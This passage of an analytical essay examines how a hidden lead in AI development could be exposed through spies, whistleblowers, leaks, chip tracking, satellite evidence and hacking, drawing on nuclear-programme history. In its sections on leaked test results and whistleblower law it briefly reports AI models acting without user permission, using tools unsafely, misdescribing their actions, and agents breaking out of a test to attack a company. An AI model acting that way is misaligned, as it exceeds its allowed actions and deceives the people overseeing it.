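The argument for restricting foreign-born staff is that a hostile government has more ways to influence them. It may control their relatives' jobs or freedom, appeal to their patriotism, or offer them a career at home. Ding and Alfozan were both foreign citizens with business interests abroad. Both were also permanent residents of the United States, so a hiring rule based on immigration status would have excluded them only if it barred permanent residents too.

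A laboratory that excluded everyone born abroad would probably lose a large share of its best researchers, and with them part of the lead it wanted to protect. The research group MacroPolo estimated in its *Global AI Talent Tracker* that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, compared with 37% in the United States. The estimate covers universities as well as companies, and it includes people who have since become American citizens. American law also generally forbids employers from rejecting people for their national origin or, in many cases, their citizenship, unless a law or government contract requires it.

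How much the company would reduce the risk of espionage by excluding foreign-born staff depends on how much more likely they are to spy than their colleagues. Suppose 300 people know about a programme, and the 100 born abroad are each three times as likely to spy as the others. Excluding those 100 would cut the risk by about 60%. If the company then hired 100 native-born replacements, the reduction would shrink to 40%. If the two groups were equally likely to spy, replacing one with the other would not reduce the risk. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI researchers. A count of prosecutions would be a poor guide, because investigators may look harder at people with foreign ties.

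The wartime record suggests that birthplace is a poor guide to who will spy. Of the four known spies at Los Alamos, only Fuchs was a foreigner. Vetting Nvidia's employees would also have missed the alleged operation against the company, since Alice Huang did not work there.

People whom a company rejects can strengthen a rival. In the 1950s the United States accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communist sympathies and eventually let him leave for China, where he helped lead the missile programme. An AI researcher forced out of an American laboratory would leave with years of experience and could describe a hidden lead without having agreed to spy.

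Companies can instead vet people according to what they know and monitor what they do. A stricter background check for 30 people who see every test result would lose far fewer skilled workers than a ban covering thousands. Both engineers also left evidence unrelated to where they were born. Ding sent confidential files to a personal account and hid two outside jobs. Alfozan asked an internal tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and executives' calendars, according to the criminal complaint. An alert security team could have asked about either engineer's behavior earlier.

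Monitoring works best against people who take documents, but an employee can expose a covert lead without taking any. Someone who never copies a file and passes on only what they learn in a normal day's work leaves no unusual computer activity to detect. Intrusive surveillance may also drive away researchers or make loyal employees resentful.

### Why human sources may become more valuable

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, predicts that AI will make human sources more important. His article, *Espionage in Our AI Future*, was published in March 2026 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The views are his own, and he is recommending what intelligence services should do, not reporting what they are doing.

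Mulligan's first reason is that when every spy service can afford good hacking tools and satellite images, none gains much advantage over the others from them. He compares this with betting on horses, where statistical models once made a few gamblers rich but are now so common that the remaining profit comes from judgement the models lack. For a spy service, the equivalent is information that only a person can supply, such as leaders' intentions or the contents of a computer with no outside connection. A company's decision to conceal a model could be this sort of information.

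He also expects AI to fill communications with convincing fakes. A country could hide ten genuine phone calls among a hundred fake ones. An eavesdropper couldn't tell which were real, but a human source might. A company could try the same with false test results, and a rival would then need an insider to identify the real ones.

The third reason is that people can communicate without electronics. If AI weakens encryption or makes it easy to impersonate a source, a note left at an agreed place will become more attractive. But cameras and pattern-recognition software could track an intelligence officer for weeks and identify anyone who crosses his path.

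Mulligan says case officers should learn to recognise certain subjects, including the performance of the most advanced models and the security around them. An officer without technical training might hear a remark about an extraordinary test result and fail to report it. He thinks basic training would be enough, since specialists at headquarters can judge the details.

AI researchers may also have unusual reasons to talk. Besides money, ideology, blackmail and vanity, Mulligan points to doubts about the work itself. Some researchers fear that AI could destroy humanity, and a contest between countries may seem trivial to them. He suggests that American officers tell such people that only the United States can be trusted to develop AI carefully. A Chinese or Russian officer could make the same appeal for another country, and Hall had convinced himself of something similar about the Soviet Union.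 Vetting for foreign relatives or debts would not find someone with this motive.

The argument makes a stronger case that human sources are valuable than that intelligence services can recruit them. A spy inside a laboratory may be worth far more than before but still be too hard to recruit or meet safely. AI also helps people fabricate secrets. Someone who has never seen a hidden model could use a public one to write plausible test reports and sell them to several governments. A service that has bought such forgeries may distrust the next volunteer, even an honest one.

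Mulligan concedes that intelligence from human sources loses value overall as fewer people have access to secrets, which would happen at a laboratory that replaced most of its researchers with AI.

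## Leaks and whistleblowing by AI staff

Employees of an AI company can expose its lead even if no rival recruits them as spies. They may go to a regulator or a newspaper out of conscience, talk because of a grievance, or carelessly say too much to a friend. Those who change jobs will remember their old employer's results. Gossip and job moves are especially likely to inform a competitor.

### Conscience, grievance, gossip and job moves

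The closest recent case to a disclosure of conscience involves three OpenAI safety researchers, whose dismissal the company confirmed on October 1, 2026. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*, that organisation was helping to analyse OpenAI's models. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* notes that OpenAI did not specify what the information was or how the three had mishandled it. The researchers may have been worried about safety, or may simply have told a partner more than the rules allowed.

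No public case from 2025 or 2026 clearly shows an AI employee leaking a secret out of resentment, but a dispute at OpenAI shows how a grievance might arise. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The public dispute did not expose a hidden capability.

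The rumour that reached OpenAI about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on fluids is the most likely case of careless talk. Nobody has established who started it, though, so it may not have been careless.

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving and had accepted a job at OpenAI. Most people who change employers take only what they remember, which is much harder to prove in court than copying files. A new hire who argues strongly for one line of research, or advises against another, may reveal what worked at their last company without describing any experiments.

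Staff who move to competitors could easily expose a lead. Suppose 300 people know about an unreleased model, a tenth of them leave each year, and a third of those join a competitor. That makes ten people a year. If each has a 5% chance of revealing that the model is far ahead, there is a 40% chance that at least one competitor finds out within the year. At the rate of Soviet espionage at Los Alamos, the same 300 people would have a 21% chance of exposing the lead. The turnover and the 5% are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for people with this kind of knowledge. A company can lower the risk by paying people to wait a few months before starting a new job, so that what they know goes out of date.

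### How GPT-6.1 Astra's test results reached the press

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* summarises the internal tests behind the decision. The model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. It was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would take unauthorised actions.

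Published accounts name Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as the source of the story, though it looks like a leak. She told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve the model the same day. An insider may have tipped off the reporters first, but there is no public evidence of that.

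Internal results can therefore reach the press because a company wants to explain a decision. Cancelling a release quietly is hard when staff and customers are preparing for it, but a company that never planned to release a model would have no cancellation to explain. OpenAI could also choose how much to disclose, and readers learned about the model's faults but little about whether it was far ahead of competitors' models in mathematics or AI research.

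Two months later, Axios reported on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a better example of how a leak might expose a covert lead, though some of the sources may have had permission to talk.

### What thirty whistleblowers had in common

There are too few AI cases to show what kind of person exposes a secret, so Beri and Baker (2026) looked at other industries in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. For each case, they spent 90 minutes to three hours recording 58 details from interviews, news reports and academic work. They left a detail blank when the evidence was thin, so many of their results are minimums or ranges.

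| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible for the wrongdoing | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, alone or with others | At least 87% |
| Made a first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing | At least 67% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Had a grudge as one motive | At least 33% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

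Moral motives and grudges often went together. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in 26 cases and a grudge in ten, so at least six people had both. A company cannot refute a disclosure just by showing that the person who made it had a grudge.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. An AI company may therefore hear an objection first and have a chance to respond. Most of the whistleblowers made their first report fairly soon, but the wrongdoing often continued for years. In the 19 cases where it was ongoing and its end date was known, half lasted three years or more. If an AI lead became decisive within months, a disclosure could take effect too late to matter.

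The sample was drawn at random from lists that favour people who became famous. Anonymous sources rarely do, so 13% is probably too low for whistleblowers in general. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and point out that their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded. The sample is also small. Even if the lists were unbiased, moral motives in 26 of 30 cases would be consistent with a true share of about 69% to 96%.

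Other research supports the finding about motives. Beri and Baker cite a study of drug-industry whistleblowers who could claim a share of the money the government recovered. The whistleblowers most often gave integrity, justice and altruism as their motives. People have an obvious reason to describe themselves that way, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case.

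Neither study can provide an exposure rate, because neither counts the colleagues who knew and said nothing. They may have had the same moral objections as the whistleblowers. At least 40% of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and others with the same doubt may never have made one.

The most common kinds of wrongdoing in the sample were fraud and safety violations, and a covert AI lead may involve neither. Researchers may approve of hiding a model if they think a hostile state would copy it, just as American airmen had little reason to object to the F-117. They are more likely to object if the company hides a dangerous model from its own government, or if its leaders plan to use the model to seize power. The chance that someone speaks out depends on why the holder wants secrecy and on how many people know.

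### Letters and resignations

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026).

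According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and its signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter also disclosed no secrets, so signing it took little courage. It is good evidence that many insiders worry about the pace of AI, but a signature given with an employer's approval is little evidence of willingness to break a confidentiality agreement.

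In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter that companies found less welcome, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. The risk of signing cannot explain all of the hundredfold difference in signatures, since the companies have grown and the organisers may have recruited differently, but the difference is a reason not to treat all 1,324 signatories as potential whistleblowers.

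Employees have also opposed particular uses of AI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of them urged their companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. If a government put a hidden model to such uses, some of the people who knew about it might also object.

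Resigning publicly is a greater personal sacrifice than adding a signature, but it can reveal just as little about a company's secrets. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. An essay like this can warn people about a company without describing its unreleased models, though the author may feel freer to talk after leaving.

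### What the law protects

American law gives an AI employee more protection for reporting a crime than for reporting a capability that is alarming but legal. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have prevented OpenAI from punishing an employee who had foreseen the danger and told the government.

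California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. It protects employees who report violations of the act or warn of a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as one involving more than 50 deaths or injuries or a billion dollars in damage. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They must also report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, so the law does not protect a researcher who tells a newspaper that a hidden model is years ahead.

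The federal government has tried to weaken such state laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies to challenge "onerous" state rules on AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override such rules for three years. Congress had not passed such a measure by December 1, 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors, was then reworking her FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

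The strongest federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would also protect those who report security failures that could let a foreign power steal the technology. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending on November 5.

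Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate voted in July not to begin debate on that bill, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* says it was still stalled in early November. The Democrats have since won both houses and plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, which could give insiders another place to take their concerns.

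In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online channel where people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. The act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to such reports from August 2026. But the reports have to concern a breach, and a company does not break the act merely by having a better model than anyone realises.

Beri and Baker want the United States to pay AI whistleblowers a share of any fine, which Grassley's bill does not do. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, already pays its whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fine. Such payments would do little to expose a lawful covert lead, because there would be no fine to share.

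These laws mainly encourage people to talk to officials, who may keep the lead from the public if they decide it is valuable to national security.

### What keeps staff quiet

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. Shares that employees have yet to earn are a subtler restraint, because anyone dismissed for leaking stops receiving them without the company having to make a threat. This restraint may weaken after a company such as Anthropic sells shares to the public, since long-serving employees could then become rich enough not to care about losing the rest.

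OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks in 2024 and three more researchers in 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Новий скандал в OpenAI*. The article says the 2026 dismissals came only days after a New York Times investigation reported that OpenAI's leaders had ignored staff warnings about safety. The dismissals may deter some colleagues from leaking and anger others.

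A leaker could lose future jobs as well as the current one. Beri and Baker mention Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests how much a researcher might forfeit by becoming unemployable. They also quote Aschenbrenner's description of AI researchers in San Francisco as a "weirdly-small circle" who work and socialise together. Whistleblowers in such a circle risk losing friends as well as colleagues, which could discourage deliberate disclosures. But gossip also travels quickly there, so careless disclosures could become more likely.

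If a government classified the work, anyone who disclosed it could go to prison. That would deter many people but not everyone, as Edward Snowden showed. Intelligence accounted for a fifth of the cases in Beri and Baker's sample, more than any other industry. The lists they used probably favour dramatic stories about spies and secrets, so this does not mean that intelligence staff are unusually likely to talk.

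China has more direct ways to control AI staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal how far China had progressed. The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could not travel freely because its parent company held their passports. Such limits remove the kind of opportunity Pasechnik used to defect. Chinese researchers also have no free domestic press to turn to. A covert lead in China is therefore less likely to come out through a newspaper, and foreign governments would depend more on espionage to discover it.

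### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed outside evaluators. It had already tried something similar on a small scale after the attack on Hugging Face, when it gave the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research access to its offices for six days. METR published a report on what it found.

Embedded evaluators would add only slightly to the number of people who know about the lead. If 20 of them joined 300 insiders, the chance of exposure over three years at the Los Alamos rate would rise from 51% to 54%. Their employer and profession could matter more than their number. An evaluator who works for another organisation has no shares in the company to lose, and outsiders are more likely to believe someone who tests models professionally.

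Outside evaluators have limited independence. The company would probably require them to sign confidentiality agreements and could end their access if they said too much. Those who want to keep working with AI companies also have a reason to be discreet. The three dismissals at OpenAI suggest that a company may share some information with an outside safety organisation while strictly guarding the rest.

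If the pledges cover every internal model, including those a company never plans to release, they would make a covert lead much harder to hide from the evaluators. But a company could leave out its best model, and the evaluators might not know to ask about it. The pledges are voluntary, so a company could also withdraw from them, though a sudden withdrawal would look suspicious.

### When people would believe a leak

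Rumours of breakthroughs are common in AI, and most listeners cannot check them. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had sent the company's board a letter warning about a discovery called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and outsiders could not tell how important the discovery was. Ten months later OpenAI released o1, a model that press reports traced to the same project. The rumour had been about something real, but outsiders could not have learned from it how large OpenAI's lead was.

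A leak's value as evidence depends on how much more likely the leak would be if the lead existed than if it did not. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a company has a large covert lead. To use illustrative ratios, a rumour that is three times as likely when there is a lead should raise the estimate to about 14%. A detailed internal document might be 50 times as likely, which would raise it to 72%, and a demonstration that was 1,000 times as likely would raise it to 98%. The ratio for a document should be lower if the reader suspects a forgery.

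Several rumours are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate origins. Two independent rumours would raise the outsider's estimate to 32%, but two people repeating the same remark would leave it at 14%. A journalist who speaks to two dozen insiders can ask each of them how they know, but someone reading anonymous posts online cannot.

An insider could demonstrate what the hidden model can do without stealing it. A sceptical journalist could ask a mathematician to choose a problem that no public model can solve, and the insider could put it to the hidden model and bring back an answer. If the answer includes a proof that a computer can check, the mathematician can confirm it without trusting the insider. Repeating this with several new problems would make it less likely that a human expert had secretly solved them. But the company may record everything its staff ask the model,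 so the demonstration could also identify the leaker.

Regulators have to pick out true reports from a great many useless ones. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. An AI agency without enough expert staff could fail to recognise an accurate warning about a hidden model.

How much proof listeners need also depends on what they would do with the information. OpenAI could act on the Navier–Stokes rumour at once because being wrong would have done it little harm. A competitor might redirect some of its research on a 14% chance that a rival had found something. A government would want far better evidence before seizing a company's models or confronting another state. A newspaper would want documents or several sources before accusing a company of hiding its best work.

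## Other ways a hidden lead could come to light

A rival that hears a rumour about a hidden model can look for evidence without an insider's help, and the holder may reveal the model by using it. Whether people are the most likely source of exposure depends on how well these alternatives work. Most physical evidence shows how much computing power an organisation has, but not how good its best model is.

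### Chips, power and buildings

Only a few firms can make advanced AI chips and the fast memory they need, so a search could start with sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are in Chinese hands, and the others belong to small companies and unknown owners. Finding where the chips are is harder. The same researchers had traced only 15% of them to specific buildings, although they had looked only for large sites.

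Smuggling accounts for some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI models. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power left no public trace.

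Tracing individual shipments is slow. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 450 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate.

Estimates of a whole country's capacity are more useful. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two independent estimates. One adds up the chips China could have obtained by every possible means, and the other works out how many it would need to train and run its AI models. Both come to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In principle, a large surplus of chips over known needs would point to a hidden programme. But both estimates are very uncertain, and a secret cluster of 100,000 chips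 would be less than 4% of the total.

Planning records can reveal a site before any chips are installed. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays a Bloomberg report on locally approved projects, mostly in western Xinjiang and Qinghai. One state-owned data centre was to have about 70% of the capacity. The plans showed what the builders wanted, but not whether they could get the chips.

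Satellites can recognise a running data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable for sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but it might fail for smaller ones. A state could spread a programme across many small sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on spotting secret data centres. The state could also build in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could operate under the sea, but only in demanding conditions, and that an underground site would be much easier to maintain.

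None of this helps much against a well-known company that hides only how good its model is. A satellite photograph of its data centre looks the same whether the chips are serving customers or running an unannounced model. Power use might distinguish some kinds of work from others, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if the owner tried to deceive the observer.

### How much computing power China could hide

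*AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026, recommends an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence. Its supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. The range is an 80% interval for the start of the agreement. It assumes that China begins competently diverting chips a year beforehand, and that the United States competently carries out the scenario's policies, which include joint control of new chips and a search for all existing ones.

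Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, rounds the upper figure to 1.5% and says that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips in inspected data centres. That does not follow, because the original estimate is a share of the world's computing power. If China had a tenth of that power, 1.4% of the world's total would be 14% of China's.

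The estimate also concerns proof rather than suspicion. Washington could have worrying satellite pictures and unexplained gaps in sales records and still lack unambiguous evidence. Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, says in *Plan A* (2026) that the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

Even if China could hide that many chips, it might not gain a lead with them. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, out of about 200 million worldwide. Roughly half of the world's total is used for AI research and development, so the open projects together have about 200 times as much computing power for this work. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters calculate that a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Such a project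 could move faster with much better algorithms, but it would have to find them with far fewer experiments. A programme small enough to escape detection is therefore probably too small to get ahead, which makes a hidden model at a known company the more plausible kind of covert lead.

### Money, staff and missing papers

An organisation's accounts and recruitment can suggest that it is planning something large. A hundred thousand AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. A company could not easily hide that spending from its auditors and lenders, but a large state could hide it in its intelligence budget. The United States spent about $106 billion on intelligence in the 2024 financial year, so the chips would be less than 3% of a budget whose details are already secret.

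Researchers are harder to hide than money because there are so few of them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks thousands or tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to advancing the best models. If a government recruited 300 people from a field of 10,000, 3% of the field would stop publishing and attending conferences.

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov correctly inferred from such an absence that Western physicists were working on an atomic bomb. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. While serving as an air force lieutenant, Flyorov visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and then noticed that Western journals no longer carried any papers on fission and that the leading researchers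 had stopped publishing. He wrote to Stalin about his conclusion in April.

Flyorov could tell that the Americans were hiding something but not how far they had got. Soviet intelligence already had reports on the British work from its own sources, so his letter confirmed what part of the government knew. The same inference would be harder to make about AI companies because they have published little about their best models for years. OpenAI did not even disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model in 2023. A rival would have to notice a change, such as a whole team disappearing from public view, and then find out why.

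### Six secret nuclear programmes

Secret nuclear programmes show how physical evidence and human sources have helped expose hidden work. Like AI programmes, they need scarce equipment, large buildings and specialists. For each one, the table gives the first serious suspicion and the evidence that settled the matter. Sometimes one party had the suspicion and another received the evidence.

| Programme | What first raised suspicion | What settled it | Role of a human source |
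|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Purchases abroad | A defector, inspections and captured documents | Helped settle it |
| South Africa | Soviet satellite images of a test site, 1977 | The president's announcement, 1993 | None confirmed |
| Israel | American aerial photographs, 1958 | For the public, a technician's disclosure, 1986 | Settled it |
| Libya | Informants in a smuggling network | A seized cargo and Libya's admission, 2003 | Raised suspicion |
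| Iran's Natanz plant | For the public, an exile group's announcement, 2002 | An international inspection, 2003 | Probably raised suspicion |
| Syria's reactor | Contacts with North Korea and satellite images | Photographs from inside the building, 2007 | None confirmed |

A human source clearly raised the suspicion or helped settle it in three of the six cases, and in four if Natanz counts. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exile group that made the plant public, said it had informants in the country. Others suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave the group the information, and American agencies seem to have been watching the site already.

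Iraq shows how much inspectors and satellites can miss. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and reported no violations. Western governments knew Iraq was buying suspicious equipment but overlooked its effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. After the Gulf War of 1991, an Iraqi engineer defected and described the effort. Inspectors then photographed trucks carrying the equipment away, and in September they found documents on bomb design.

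American U-2 aircraft photographed construction near Dimona, Israel, in 1958, but Washington did not conclude that the site was a reactor until late 1960. By 1974 American intelligence believed that Israel had made nuclear weapons. The public got detailed evidence only in 1986, 28 years after the U-2 photographs, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave *The Sunday Times* dozens of photographs he had taken inside.

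Libya's suppliers exposed its secret nuclear weapons programme. American and British intelligence had recruited sources in the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology. In October 2003 they had a ship diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Muammar Gaddafi's government was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, and it gave up the programme in December. An AI programme also depends on suppliers and middlemen.

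The Syrian case is the hardest to classify. American officials had seen a puzzling building in satellite images, but its outer walls disguised the reactor inside. Israel reportedly obtained photographs of the interior by copying files from a Syrian official's computer while he was in Vienna. If that account is true, stolen files settled what the building was, rather than a recruited insider or satellite images.

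South Africa revealed its own secret in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. Some accounts say that Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for Moscow, had told the Soviets about the test site before their satellites photographed it, but this is uncertain.

Overhead images helped raise suspicion in three of the cases but did not settle any of them on their own. Human sources played a part in three of the six cases, which is weak evidence of how often they matter, because so small a sample is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The list also leaves out any programme that nobody has discovered. The cases do support the narrower claim that governments usually needed documents, inspections or testimony to know what was happening inside a suspicious building.

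Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than these weapons programmes. Its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and research needs relatively few chips. It has no equivalent of the enriched uranium that inspectors can find on a cotton swab. Human sources are therefore relatively more important, though no easier to recruit.

### What verification researchers recommend

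Since 2024, several groups have studied how governments could check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three, grouped as "personnel-based", are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. The paper treats satellite images as a less robust supplement.

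A country or company with a covert lead would not let a rival attach devices to its chips or question its staff, so only two of the six layers remain, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers willing to contact a foreign government. The label "personnel-based" also overstates the case that people would expose a lead, because intelligence agencies hack computers and intercept messages as well as recruit informants. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three personnel-based layers unclear. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

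Scher's paper builds on a draft treaty from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain kinds of AI research or make violations less likely, including eight aimed at covert projects. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the eight and intelligence gathering second, and concludes that these two would probably be the most effective. He suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family as well, which a government could do without the other side's consent.

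His reasoning depends partly on how little equipment early research needs. He cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new algorithms in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster that small. Testing whether an idea still works at a larger scale requires more chips and is easier to detect.

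These papers are less independent than they look. Scher wrote one, co-wrote the draft treaty and wrote the 2024 survey with Thiergart, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. His ranking is an informal judgement of costs and benefits, and nobody has measured how often any of the methods would succeed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more optimistic about combining methods, and claims that together they would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. But it assumes that governments have already agreed to a pause and are looking for violations.

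Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six included satellite surveillance, five protected whistleblowers, and four used human intelligence or interviews. They did not ask which of these worked best, but they concluded that finding hidden computing capacity would be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI came to need fewer chips, because small sites have fewer staff and a smaller physical footprint. Human sources and satellites would therefore become less useful at the same time.

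Automation could also reverse Scher's ranking. He points out that AI research currently needs both experts and chips, but a sufficiently capable AI could do the research with chips alone. A secret data centre with almost no researchers would have few people to inform on it, and he considers undiscovered data centres the hardest problem for any agreement.

### Breaking into computers

Remote intrusion is the strongest alternative to human sources because it can provide the same proof. An intruder who reaches the right files can read the documents a spy would take, and may be able to copy the model itself, without a willing employee.

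A small breach of this kind has already happened at OpenAI. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models, and executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public did not learn of the breach for more than a year.

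Intelligence services have far greater resources than a lone hacker, and Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand them. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, summarises a similar warning from *America's Superintelligence Project*. In that report, the Harris brothers argue that companies have to build security into their data centres from the start, because essential equipment takes years to obtain and chips can't be redesigned quickly. However, a vulnerability doesn't show that a theft has happened, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows how often they break in.

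The number of people who know about the lead affects whether hacking or insiders are the greater danger. With 300 insiders, at the Los Alamos rate, hacking would be the likelier route to exposure only if the rival had a better than 21% chance of reaching the relevant files within a year. With 30 insiders the threshold falls to 2.4%, and with 3,000 it rises to 91%. A company that cuts the number of insiders without improving its computer security may therefore make hacking the main danger.

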